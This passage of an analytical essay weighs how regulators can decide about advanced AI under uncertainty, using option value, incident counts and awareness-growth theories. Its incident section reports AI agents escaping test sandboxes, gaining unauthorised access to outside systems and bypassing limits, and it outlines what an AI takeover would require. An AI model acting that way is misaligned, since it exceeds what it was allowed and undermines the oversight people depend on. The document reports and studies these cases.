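Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that and still recommend research first. The case for waiting depends more on how fast the danger grows compared with how fast evidence accumulates. Astronomers had seven years before YR4 might hit Earth, and they lost nothing by measuring it again. COVID-19, by contrast, was spreading while officials waited for proof that it would. Waiting for research on AI looks much safer if AI will take decades to transform society, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, than if it will begin improving itself within a few years.

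### The value of keeping a choice open

Dividing the regulator's decision about the more powerful AI system into two equal periods makes the argument for waiting precise. Restricting the system is worth 20 per period, and allowing it is worth 50 per period if it is safe. If it is dangerous, keeping it in use for both periods leads to catastrophe in the second, for a total value of −10,000 over the two periods. Researchers will find out whether the system is safe or dangerous by the end of the first period.

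| Plan | If safe | If dangerous | Expected value at 0.38% | Expected value at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow in both periods | 100 | −10,000 | 61.6 | −203 |
| Restrict in both periods | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Restrict, then follow the research | 70 | 40 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| Allow, then follow the research | 100 | 70 | 99.9 | 99.1 |

Suppose nobody can withdraw the system once it is in use, perhaps because copies have spread. The last plan is then impossible. At 0.38%, the superforecasters' estimate, a regulator who had to decide once and for all would allow the system. But restricting it and waiting for the research is worth 69.9, which is 8.3 more than allowing it now. This difference is the option value, which is what the regulator gains by keeping the choice open until the evidence arrives. The break-even probability falls from 0.59% to 0.30%.

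Now suppose the regulator can withdraw the system but can't lift a restriction, perhaps because the companies and engineers would leave for good. That rules out the third plan. At 3%, the AI experts' estimate, a regulator deciding once and for all would restrict the system, which is worth 40. Allowing it and waiting for the research is worth 99.1.

Option value therefore favours delaying whichever step people can't undo. That step may be regulation or deployment, so people who recommend waiting for evidence have to say which one they would delay. They don't always need a probability to choose. Restricting a system and then acting on what the research finds is at least as good as restricting it permanently, whether the system is safe or dangerous, so a regulator can reject a permanent restriction without knowing the odds.

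The example assumes that the research will succeed. If it fails, the regulator has given up 30 in the first period and knows no more than before. At 0.38%, the research must have at least a 72% chance of settling the question for restricting first to be better than allowing the system.

Narayanan and Kapoor give some reasons to doubt that research will settle the question. They expect people who fear superintelligence and people who see AI as a normal technology to keep disagreeing, because evidence is unlikely to resolve the dispute. They also agree with Marchant and Stevens, two scholars of technology governance, that it is hard to identify AI's risks before deployment. If researchers can learn about the danger only by watching people use the system, they will learn little by restricting it first. This weakens the comparison with an asteroid that astronomers could measure from a safe distance,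 though it is consistent with the claim that research could in principle show the risk to be zero.

Allowing the system first has a different weakness, because the catastrophe may happen before research settles the question. Suppose a dangerous system has a 20% chance of causing the catastrophe during the first period. At a 3% probability that the system is dangerous, allowing it first is now worth 38.7, less than the 40 from restricting it permanently.

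### Which step is harder to undo

The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the US government's guide to analysing regulations, tells federal agencies that they might consider deferring a decision when their uncertainty comes from a lack of data, but that delay and further research both have costs. The government replaced this version in November 2023 but, as Dudley recounts in an article on the revisions, reinstated it in February 2025.

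The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* similarly argues for treating delay as a third choice, alongside regulating now and not regulating. Real options analysis comes from finance, where investors put a price on being able to decide later. The draft of the 2023 circular recognised that the method is useful, particularly for decisions that are hard to reverse, but the Center objects that the draft would have applied it too narrowly.

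When an agency has no rule yet, deferring the decision usually lets the activity continue. If the activity is training a powerful AI system, the agency can still regulate later but may no longer be able to prevent the training. But if an agency must approve a product before anyone can sell it, deferring the decision keeps the product off the market.

Companies can reverse some kinds of deployment. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, although it can't undo what people have already done with the model. It can't recall a model once the weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) have been published or stolen. Human extinction is the extreme case of an irreversible outcome, since nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

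Repealing a law doesn't always undo its effects. The AI Futures Project regrets that earlier generations held back nuclear power, because rebuilding the industry could now take decades. Delay can also lead to deaths, which no later decision can reverse. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that scientists learned to cure just a few years later. If AI could bring such cures forward, some of the people who die during a delay would otherwise have lived.

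Both steps can therefore do permanent harm, but extinction would do far more. A year's delay in curing a disease could cause a great many deaths, while extinction would kill everyone and rule out any later cures. This favours delaying deployment when the chance of extinction is high enough to matter. The regulator still has to judge whether the chance is that high, so option value reduces but doesn't remove the need for a probability.

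### A wait between one model and the next

Amodei wants to delay a step in development instead. In September 2026 he called for companies to improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In November he proposed legislation that would include limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same. He opposes stopping development altogether, partly because he thinks authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

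BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before developers use a new frontier model to improve the next one. He says that models can't yet build their successors without human help but may soon be able to. If people could lose control of that process once it starts, starting it is the irreversible step, so option value favours delaying it.

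The delay is short, so it needn't reveal much to be worthwhile. If each period in the regulator's example lasts a year, restricting the system for 60 days costs about 5 and restricting it for 90 days costs about 7. At a 0.38% probability of catastrophe, the 60-day wait is worthwhile if tests during that time have at least a 13% chance of exposing a dangerous system. The 90-day wait needs about a 19% chance. Both figures assume the developer would keep the system out of use after a bad result. If no test result would change the decision, waiting would have no option value.

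Developers can also use a delay to make an AI system safer, even if they learn nothing new about the odds. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by then.

Anthropic itself waits only 14 days before using a new model to help build the next. BNN Bloomberg sees this as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep up with competitors and satisfy investors. Amodei says that the company may lengthen the wait and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately working on its successor. The difference between 14 days and 60 suggests why he wants legislation, since a company that waits alone can lose ground to competitors that don't wait.

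### What the 2026 incidents can measure

Researchers gained new evidence in 2026 from AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes a review, prompted by the disclosure, which found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during hacking tests.

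Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, which the original search had missed, and gives the number of transcripts searched. The UK AI Security Institute ran a separate hacking test on Claude Mythos 5. In some runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

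| Cases counted | Number with an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of the UK institute's test | 9 of 43 | 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's first search, of hacking tests with possible internet access | 3 of about 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's wider search, of many kinds of transcript | 4 of about 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

The UK result is a frequency of the kind Knight required for risk. If the 43 runs were independent, the underlying rate is probably between about 11% and 35%. But that rate applies to one model in one test, with internet access enabled and the usual safeguards against hacking disabled. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests, so its future tests may produce a different rate.

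The other rates show how much depends on the reference class. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model probably had no chance to break into anything, so counting them all makes incidents look extremely rare. All four of Anthropic's cases came from tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the open internet. The rate therefore depends on both how Claude behaves and how often people misconfigure tests.

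The number of incidents is uncertain too. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first reports, in September, under a new OpenAI disclosure framework. In October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had rated two further incidents "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. The newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Many of these may turn out to be trivial, but any count based on published cases is likely to be too low.

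These incidents also bear on Narayanan and Kapoor's assumption that systems that misbehave will fail early tests and go back for redesign. Testing exposed some of the behaviour, and companies responded to it. But Anthropic took until August to find an incident from January, so a system can fail a test without anyone noticing in time.

Precursors of this kind may become a measurable risk if companies keep counting them in the same way. To estimate the probability of catastrophe, a forecaster also needs to know how often a precursor leads to one. Suppose agents gain unauthorised access to outside systems 100 times a year. If each case has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to catastrophe, the yearly probability is about 0.01%. If each has a one-in-10,000 chance, it is about 1%. These two probabilities are on opposite sides of the regulator's original break-even probability, even though the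 number of incidents is the same.

Small AI incidents may differ from a catastrophe in kind as well as scale, unlike small and large asteroid impacts. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes much milder behaviour, such as submitting a form on a real website without permission or using link-shortening services to get around a limit. A model that does this may only be too persistent. To take over from humanity, a system would also have to acquire resources, avoid detection and defeat people trying to stop it.

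Counting can't show that the probability is zero either. Without a model of how the danger arises, a regulator would have to watch about 500 comparable civilisations adopt the system without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the probability was below 0.59%. Since there is only one civilisation to observe, research can settle the question only by explaining how an incident would grow into a catastrophe and testing whether people could stop it at each stage.

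## Ignorance: harms that nobody has listed

Researchers can explain how an AI incident would grow into a catastrophe only for the routes they have thought of. If there are harms, or routes to them, that nobody has listed, AI risk involves ignorance as well as Knightian uncertainty. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that it does, and propose a way to identify more of these harms and routes.

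### Why the list may be incomplete

Carpenter and colleagues compare AI with medicine. When regulators worry that a new drug will damage the liver, they know what liver damage looks like, how to detect it and how much harm it does. They don't know how likely the drug is to cause it, but trials can help them estimate that. Medicine took more than a century to develop the shared vocabulary, diagnostic tests and reporting systems that make this possible.

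Regulators of advanced AI can name broad dangers, such as attacks on power grids or the design of new pathogens, but they can't describe all the events these include. Probability theory assigns numbers to events that people can describe and tell apart. Carpenter and colleagues therefore think the usual methods fail before anyone estimates any probabilities. They call this ignorance "radical uncertainty".

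The contrast with medicine is overstated, though. The economists Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, use a new medicine, which may have long-term side effects that nobody foresaw, as their example of a choice with unlisted outcomes. The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, think people make decisions with incomplete lists all the time. Nobody can list every way AI might do harm, but that would make AI special only if the unlisted harms made up an unusually large part of the danger, which nobody can measure directly.

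There may be indirect evidence of harms that nobody has listed. Steele and Stefánsson point out that people can't predict what they will become aware of, but they do learn which situations tend to produce surprises, such as the introduction of new and radical technologies. Their example is a plan to cool the planet by reducing the sunlight that reaches it. Advanced AI seems at least as likely to produce surprises.

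### Writing the scenarios down

US law requires insurers to estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks. One exercise described a car bomb on a particular street corner in Atlanta, at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday, that spreads radioactive caesium about 10 kilometres downwind. No such attack has ever happened. Carpenter and colleagues want to do the same for AI, again and again. An agency, which could be a government body, a non-profit or an insurer, would work with a group of underwriters, the specialists who put a price on risks for insurers:

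1. The agency writes a detailed scenario that sets out who does what and in what order.
2. The underwriters estimate how likely the scenario is and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, they update their estimates for events that have really happened.
4. The agency combines all the estimates into a new total.
5. It publishes the scenario and the total.
6. It writes another scenario, and the process starts again.

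In one sample scenario, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in twenty New York subway cars, which 5,000 people then ride in. The detail gives the underwriters something definite to estimate and can also reveal a point where someone could have stopped the attack, such as when the terrorist asks the AI system for help.

If the underwriters think an attack would happen once in 500 years and cost $100 billion, the expected loss is $200 million a year. If an analyst outside this process has only a one-in-four chance of thinking of the attack, that analyst will, on average, count $50 million of the yearly loss and miss the other $150 million.

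Carpenter and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They also prove that the process helps most in its early rounds and when other analysts are slow to think of the scenarios themselves. They didn't run a trial or simulation, and they say the best way to find out whether the idea has any value is to try it.

The proofs show less than they may appear to, because they measure the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate instead of the truth. If the true expected loss were $20 million, the underwriters would be wrong by $180 million and the analyst by only $30 million. The Atlanta exercise doesn't help much here either, because insurers were asked for their losses if the bomb went off, but not for the probability that it would. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to probabilities of extinction applies to that missing probability.

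Carpenter and colleagues worry that a frightening story could inflate an estimate. Their main safeguard is to separate the storytellers from the underwriters, so that the underwriters can judge a vivid scenario extremely unlikely. They also warn regulators not to adopt the most restrictive policy just because someone has imagined the end of the world.

Even if the process works, some scenarios will remain unimagined. Carpenter and colleagues accept this and don't try to estimate how many. They suggest a longer list could make people overconfident about what is still missing. AI systems with harmful goals might also deliberately choose actions that nobody has prepared for, so the agency may need to keep some scenarios secret.

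In their model, each new scenario leaves a little less to discover. Karni and Vierø allow for discoveries that make people expect more surprises. As explorers mapped the Earth, fewer places remained unmapped, but the discovery of DNA's structure opened up new questions and made scientists more aware of how much they didn't know. If discovering AI harms is more like the DNA case, a regulator could reasonably expect more surprises after several rounds of scenarios than before the first.

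### Adding "something else" to the table

A regulator who adds a column headed "something else" needs numbers to put in it. Karni and Vierø assign this catch-all outcome a probability and a utility, a number for how good or bad the outcome is to the person choosing.

Suppose a patient assigns a utility of 100 to success and 0 to failure. An old medicine works 60% of the time and a new one 70%, so their expected utilities are 60 and 70. The patient then allows a 5% chance that the new medicine will have some effect that nobody has thought of, and assigns that effect a utility of −200. The new medicine's expected utility falls to 56.5, below the old one's 60. If the patient found the unknown exciting and assigned it a utility of 50 instead, the new medicine's expected utility would be 69, and the patient would still choose it.

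Karni and Vierø infer this utility from people's choices and interpret it as fear or excitement about the unknown. That may describe a patient well, but a regulator has to justify a decision to others, and the regulator's feelings about surprises are not evidence of what the surprises will be.

In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) give each possibility a weight between zero and one for how far it belongs on the list. These weights needn't add up to one. The decision-maker only has to set limits on how much better one option could be than the other if something unlisted happens, rather than put a value on the catch-all.

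In the regulator's example, at a 0.38% probability of catastrophe, allowing the system is worth 21.6 more than restricting it. If the regulator uses the probabilities as weights for the two listed outcomes and gives "something else" a weight of 0.05, the two options break even when restriction is better by 432 (21.6 divided by 0.05) in the unlisted case. The regulator should restrict the system if restriction's advantage in that case would always be at least 432, and allow it if the advantage could never exceed 432. If the advantage could fall on either side of 432, the calculation gives no answer.

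For advanced AI, the limits will usually lie on either side, because the surprise might be a new kind of disaster or the pandemic from the earlier example, which only the more powerful system could stop. Dominitz and Manski also concede that people may find it hard to choose a weight for the catch-all.

### When a new outcome reverses the choice

Sooner or later, somebody may discover one of the missing outcomes. The regulator then has to find some probability for it by lowering the others. In Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, the rule is to reduce all the old probabilities in the same proportion, so that their relative odds stay the same. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) gives the rule as a formula. If P₀ and P₁ are the probabilities before and after the discovery, then for any two of the old events E and F:

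P₁(E) / P₁(F) = P₀(E) / P₀(F)

Suppose the regulator has accepted the 0.38% estimate and is about to allow the system. Researchers then discover that it can corrupt other AI systems that hospitals and power companies rely on, a possibility nobody had considered. The regulator gives this outcome a probability of 3% and a value of −1,000.

| | No listed harm | Catastrophe | Corrupted systems |
|---|---|---|---|
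| Probability before | 99.62% | 0.38% | Not listed |
| Probability after | 96.63% | 0.37% | 3% |
| Allow | 100 | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| Restrict | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The value of allowing the system has fallen from 61.6 to 29.8, so the regulator now restricts it. The decision changed only because of the new column, since the odds between the first two columns are still about 262 to 1 and catastrophe has become slightly less likely.

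But the discovery might also be evidence about the old outcomes. If developers missed something this serious, they may understand their system less well than the regulator thought, in which case the regulator should raise its probability of catastrophe. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, ask how people should revise their beliefs in such cases. In a seminar abstract for Stockholm University, Stefánsson describes Karni and Vierø's rule as "not generally fitting" and says that he and Steele defend a more restricted one. Valenzuela-Stookey has extended the original rule to discoveries that rule out some of the old possibilities.

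Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, proposes that people who discover a possibility they had not considered should first work out how it changes their list of possibilities, and only then assign probabilities. The first step matters a great deal for AI, because a newly discovered danger may be a new outcome or a new route to an outcome already on the list.

Karni and Vierø distinguish these cases with examples from history. Syphilis was a new outcome for Europeans. French doctors in Panama during the first attempt to build the canal already knew of yellow fever, but not of its link to the bowls of water they put under the legs of hospital beds to keep ants away. The bowls bred the mosquitoes that spread the disease.

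A newly discovered route to human extinction from AI would be like the bowls of water. Suppose the 0.38% covers only the routes people already know, and the regulator gives the new route a probability of 1%. Karni and Vierø's rule reduces the 0.38% very slightly, but adding the new route's 1% brings the total probability of catastrophe to about 1.38%. This is more than three times the old estimate, although the same rule lowered the estimate when researchers found a new outcome.

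### How finely to describe the danger

Whether the danger of extinction involves ignorance depends on how finely the regulator describes it. The outcomes "humanity goes extinct" and "humanity survives" cover every possible future, so the regulator can miss a possibility only when listing the ways extinction could happen.

De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* defends the "refinement view", on which discovering a possibility means dividing up one that was already there, even if it was only "something else". This view fits a forecaster who estimates the overall chance of extinction from AI and makes some allowance for unknown routes. When somebody discovers one of those routes, the forecaster has already counted at least part of its risk and needn't add the whole 1%. But Carlsmith's calculation covers only AI systems that take power from humanity, so the risk from any separate route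 would have to be added to his total.

In practice, people may not make the right allowance. Karni and Vierø describe a theory by the economists David Ahn and Haluk Ergin in which the probability people give to an event depends on how finely its description divides it into parts. The probabilities of the parts can then add up to more or less than the probability of the whole. Forecasters who behave like this would change their estimate of the probability of extinction when they saw it divided into routes, even if they learned nothing new.

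Describing outcomes coarsely also makes them harder to value. "Humanity survives" covers everything from great prosperity to misery under a permanent dictatorship, and may include outcomes nobody has thought of. The regulator therefore has a complete list but can't be sure that "humanity survives" is worth 100. Extinction is unusually well suited to a coarse description, because everybody is dead however it happens.

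The right level depends on the policy:

- **Whether to allow a more powerful system.** The regulator needs the total probability of catastrophe, or a rule such as maximin that does without it. A complete list of routes isn't necessary.
- **Which dangerous abilities to test for.** Here the regulator does need the routes. A test for help with nerve agents won't detect a danger that has nothing to do with chemistry.
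- **Whether to require a reliable way to switch systems off.** The regulator needs to know only what many routes have in common. An off switch could stop a harm that nobody foresaw, as long as people noticed it in time and the system couldn't prevent them from using the switch.

So a regulator can't avoid every decision about AI by pointing out that some harms are unforeseeable. But unlisted routes to harm make the first decision harder, because they are one reason why nobody has a well-founded estimate of the total probability. The regulator can justify restriction by showing that known routes alone have a probability above 0.59%, since any others would only add to it. To show that the total is below 0.59%, though, the regulator also has to account for the routes that nobody has found.

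Defences can also be missing from the list. Somebody might invent one that makes a known route to harm much less dangerous, so the risk estimate for that route could be too high as well as too low.

### Unlisted benefits

When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, some people thought importing coal was a reasonable alternative. Steele and Stefánsson point out that the decision-makers were unaware of one of the best reasons for choosing hydropower, which is that it usually does much less damage to the climate than coal.

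Carpenter and colleagues leave the benefits of AI out of their model. A regulator who used only their process would add new losses in every round but no gains, and so would lean towards restriction even if AI's unforeseen benefits exceeded those losses. The regulator could correct for this by also asking for scenarios in which AI has unexpected benefits.

Dominitz and Manski quote the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who defend precaution when people understand one option well, the other depends heavily on unknowns, and "most surprises are unpleasant". In the regulator's table, this means assuming that restriction would be the better choice if something unlisted happened. Whether the regulator should give up the 21.6 that allowing the system appears to offer then depends on how much better restriction would be in that case.

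There is some reason to make that assumption about AI. Companies have a strong incentive to look for benefits they can sell, and Carpenter and colleagues cite evidence that research on AI's benefits is far outpacing research on its risks. If people have searched harder for benefits, more of what remains undiscovered may be harmful. But many people are now paid to look for AI's dangers, and some of the most valuable uses of a general technology are hard to foresee. Past surprises are also hard to use as evidence. For example, the European Environment Agency deliberately chose hazards that regulators were slow to act on for its study, so the study can't show how often surprises are good.

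A better reason to treat unlisted harms and benefits differently is that extinction is permanent, while society can usually still discover the benefits after a delay. The exception is a benefit that would itself prevent extinction, as stopping the pandemic might, because restriction could then be a mistake that can't be undone.

Ignorance therefore doesn't favour the same side in every decision. The claim that unknown harms and benefits cancel out needs evidence, as does the claim that most surprises are unpleasant.

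## Arguments that radical uncertainty favours going ahead

Some writers argue that governments should let companies go on building AI because nobody can foresee where it will lead. The economist Tyler Cowen made the best-known version of this argument in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution.

### Cowen's argument from history

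Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, which means treating every specific story about the distant future as unlikely, including the stories that end in extinction. He thinks people can neither list AI's long-run effects nor say how likely they are, so his agnosticism covers both ignorance and Knightian uncertainty. When printing began, he writes, nobody had any real idea of the changes it would bring, and people were no better at foreseeing the effects of fossil fuels or fire. Printing helped make the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and may have contributed to Europe's wars of religion. Cowen thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have printing.

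Cowen also argues that thoughtful people end up frightened because destroying things is easier than creating them, which makes a story of destruction easier to tell than one about how a changed world would hold together. He also thinks that the longer people discuss the future in the abstract, the more pessimistic they get and the more they suffer from an "illusion of predictability".

Cowen expects readers to ask whether they would board a plane without knowing whether it could land safely. He answers that staying on the ground isn't an option, because he thinks upheaval is coming whatever Americans decide about AI. They have lived through an unusually calm period, with little physical danger and no radical technological change, and he believes it is ending. In his view, AI at least offers large benefits in return for the upheaval. He still supports research on making AI systems safe, and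 has funded some of it.

The most persuasive version of this argument is that if detailed predictions about new technologies are usually worthless, a society may do better to allow new technologies and fix problems as they appear than to act on whichever prediction sounds most convincing. This general rule has a good record so far. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* extends the record back to agriculture, which destroyed the hunter-gatherers' world and would have looked to them like an existential risk.

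But the record comes entirely from technologies whose worst effects people survived. The descendants of hunter-gatherers are alive to judge that agriculture was worth the trouble, but after an extinction nobody could make that judgment or fix the problem. The rule's past success is therefore weak evidence that it would work for a technology that could cause extinction.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

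The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to reason that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander says people had made the same mistake for years about when advanced AI would arrive. They had no idea, treated that as a reason not to worry, and then saw AI improve faster than most of them expected.

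Alexander couldn't find a strong version of Cowen's argument, so he considered three possible readings and rejected them all. One is that things rarely wipe out humanity, so people should stick with a very low probability unless there is strong evidence for a higher one. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* makes a similar argument. It says that the base rate for human extinction is zero, so any estimate of the danger from technology should start from zero too, though it acknowledges that the past is a limited guide.

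Alexander replies that the base rate depends on what one counts. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has killed everyone, which suggests a rate near 0%, but a more intelligent species has replaced its ancestors about a dozen times, which suggests a rate near 100%. The second list is weaker than he suggests, because nobody knows whether the successors caused most of those extinctions. But even the first list can't show that the risk is below the regulator's break-even probability of 0.59%, because a perfect record over a hundred inventions rules out, with 95% confidence, only probabilities above about 3% per invention.

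On another reading, extinction is just one of many possible outcomes, so if humanity dies in one of a hundred possible futures, the chance is only 1%. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship 100 miles long approaching the Earth. The aliens might want to share their technology, study us, buy uranium, convert us to their religion or colonise Venus, or they might have died long ago. Anyone with enough imagination can list a hundred possibilities, only one of which is that the aliens kill everybody, and then lower the probability to 0.5% by thinking of another hundred.

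Like the principle of insufficient reason, counting scenarios fails because the answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. "The aliens want to study us" covers an enormous range of events, while "the aliens want to give us gingerbread for religious reasons" covers hardly any, yet each counts as one scenario. It isn't clear that Cowen meant to count scenarios, but he writes that extinction is a distant possibility "just like every other future you might be trying to imagine", and that this should not impress anyone much.

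On the remaining reading, people should assume a danger doesn't exist until somebody proves it does. Alexander compares this to early 2020, when some doctors dismissed the idea that the new coronavirus could spread between people because there was no evidence for it, even though nobody had done the study that could have provided evidence either way.

Alexander then proposes that a person asked whether "bloxors are greeblic", where both key words are meaningless, should answer 50% by default, and that anyone who gives a different number has to justify it. This has the same problem as counting scenarios. Suppose the person also answers 50% when asked whether bloxors are "plimsy" and whether they are "dask", and then learns that bloxors can be only one of the three. The three answers add up to 150%. Alexander could reply that the person has now learned something about bloxors and should change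 each answer to a third. But then the answer depends on which alternatives somebody happened to mention, which was his complaint about the starship list.

The 50% default also wouldn't help with AI, because people know much more about AI than about bloxors. Alexander himself doesn't apply it to AI. He put the chance of extinction at 33% in the same post, and Pinker (2026) reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander's estimates have ranged from one in five to one in three. A regulator who adopted 50% merely because nobody knows the risk, and restricted AI, would have as poor a reason as one who adopted 1% for the same reason and allowed it. Alexander's argument still shows that every estimate, including a low one, needs reasons to support it.

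Alexander made a similar reply to the psychologist Steven Pinker, a long-standing sceptic about AI catastrophe, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). He accepts that AI progress will level off eventually, but sees no good argument that it will do so at any particular point, such as just before AI reaches human level. Uncertainty about the ceiling is no reason to assume either a low one or a very high one, so people who expect AI systems far beyond human ability also need evidence.

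### Predicting the ending without the details

Pinker's article opens with a story from *AI 2027*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project that Alexander co-wrote. In the story, an AI system releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030, waits until they have infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones then kill the survivors, including sailors on submarines. The story is almost certainly wrong as told, because each added detail also has to come true, and this is the part of Cowen's argument that holds up best.

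A regulator can infer little about the total probability of disaster from the low probability of each particular scenario. A thousand different scenarios with a probability of 0.01% each would add up to 10% if no two of them could both happen. People can also sometimes forecast a total correctly while getting the details wrong. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their figures may have been perfectly accurate, but they gave little thought to whether mainframes, laptops or games consoles would meet that demand. Harford argues that the forecast was no use to the company, which needed to know what to build. But for a regulator deciding whether to allow a more powerful AI system, the total probability of disaster matters more than how the disaster would happen.

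Some of Cowen's critics say that their fears don't depend on any particular story about how AI would cause a disaster. They expect that if companies build systems that are much more capable than people, can copy themselves and pursue goals, those systems will end up in control by one route or another. This avoids having to defend a detailed story, but it needs premises that people dispute, such as that developers would fail to notice and correct dangerous goals. Critics sometimes go further and say that an agnostic ought to be pessimistic, because most possible arrangements of the world would be bad for humans. This treats every arrangement as equally likely, when people are trying hard to bring about the few they like.

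An admirer of the philosopher David Hume could defend Cowen's agnosticism more carefully. Hume held that people learn what causes what from experience, and he distrusted long chains of reasoning because something usually upsets them. Nobody has experience of an AI system far more capable than humans, so nobody should be confident about what it would do. On this view, people should widen their estimates, pay more attention to how existing systems behave and less to abstract argument, and keep funding safety research.

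This is good advice, but it also counts against confident optimism. Suppose an agnostic accepts a 12% chance that future evidence will justify putting the danger at 5%. The agnostic's estimate today must then be at least 0.6% (12% of 5%), just above the regulator's break-even point. Someone whose estimate is well below that point must be fairly sure that no alarming evidence will turn up, and a follower of Hume has little basis for that confidence.

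### Cowen's challenge to bet on it

Cowen has since taken a different approach, asking why people who fear AI don't invest accordingly. In *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), an August post on Marginal Revolution, he suggests that they spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, contracts that pay out if share prices fall far enough. He argues that in many of the bad scenarios, the puts would pay out during a period of great alarm before everyone dies. Few worriers buy them, and he suspects this is because they sense, deep down, that "it really won't be that bad".

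The writer Tom Chivers, whom Cowen quotes, explained that he mostly expects AI to boost the economy enormously, with some chance that it kills everyone. Betting against the market would be a mistake if the economy booms and pointless if everyone dies. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, adds that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as to buy shares in the chip-maker Nvidia.

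People who don't buy puts may still believe that AI could cause extinction, as an invented example shows. Suppose a year's worth of puts costs $10,000 and pays $500,000 in a crash. The puts break even, on average, if each year has a 2% chance of a crash that leaves markets working long enough to collect. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance over the next decade, or about 1% a year, would lose money on average even if every catastrophe began with such a crash. Cowen replies that the puts are insurance, but people accept an average loss on insurance because they expect to need the money afterwards.

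Even if everyone who says they worry about AI were insincere, that would be only very indirect evidence about AI. Cowen also can't easily combine this argument with the claim that nobody can foresee AI's long-run effects. If that claim is true, the worriers' intuition that things will turn out all right isn't worth much either.

### What a government may impose on people who disagree

Even someone who accepts all of Alexander's criticisms could think that a government has no right to restrict AI on such uncertain grounds, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They take it as a core principle of liberal democracy that the state shouldn't limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject", so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants a restriction. They think justification matters most when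 a policy is expensive and burdens some people more than others. A ban on publishing powerful AI models, for example, would hurt the companies and users who benefit from open models, and the government would have to explain why they should make that sacrifice for a speculative danger.

Cowen made a cruder version of this complaint. According to EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he thinks people worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and give the state more power to avoid a risk that is "far from certain". Certainty can't be the right test, because governments ban drunk driving even though most drunk drivers get home without hurting anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is different, because nobody has good figures on AI catastrophe like those the police have on drunk driving.

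Tokson replies that their principle, taken seriously, would invalidate many existing laws and prevent most new ones. Governments already regulate in areas such as climate change, pandemics and genetic modification, where they can only estimate or guess at some of the dangers and reasonable people dispute many of the estimates. He accepts that the doubt about AI is greater, and that regulation could be a mistake if its uncertain costs outweighed its uncertain benefits, but he thinks uncertainty alone shouldn't rule it out.

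This reply succeeds against the principle as Narayanan and Kapoor state it, but they apply it less strictly. For policies with lower stakes, such as preparing for economic disruption, they consider it less important that every reasonable person accept the forecast. So they seem to hold that more severe restrictions need stronger justification. By that standard, a government would need very good evidence to stop companies from training AI systems, but much weaker evidence to make them report accidents. Tokson's own example, California's proposed SB 1047, falls somewhere in between, because it would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. The two sides disagree less about this kind of law than they seem to.

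A deeper problem is that the principle covers only the freedom of those who want to build or use AI. A government that lets a company store explosives beside a row of houses is relying on the belief that the store is safe. The neighbours can reasonably reject that belief, and they will die if it is wrong. Permission to build a dangerous AI system would expose everyone in the same way, and the belief that the system is safe enough is just as controversial as the belief that it isn't. The principle can't settle whether to allow the system until someone decides whether exposing people to a possible catastrophe limits their freedom.

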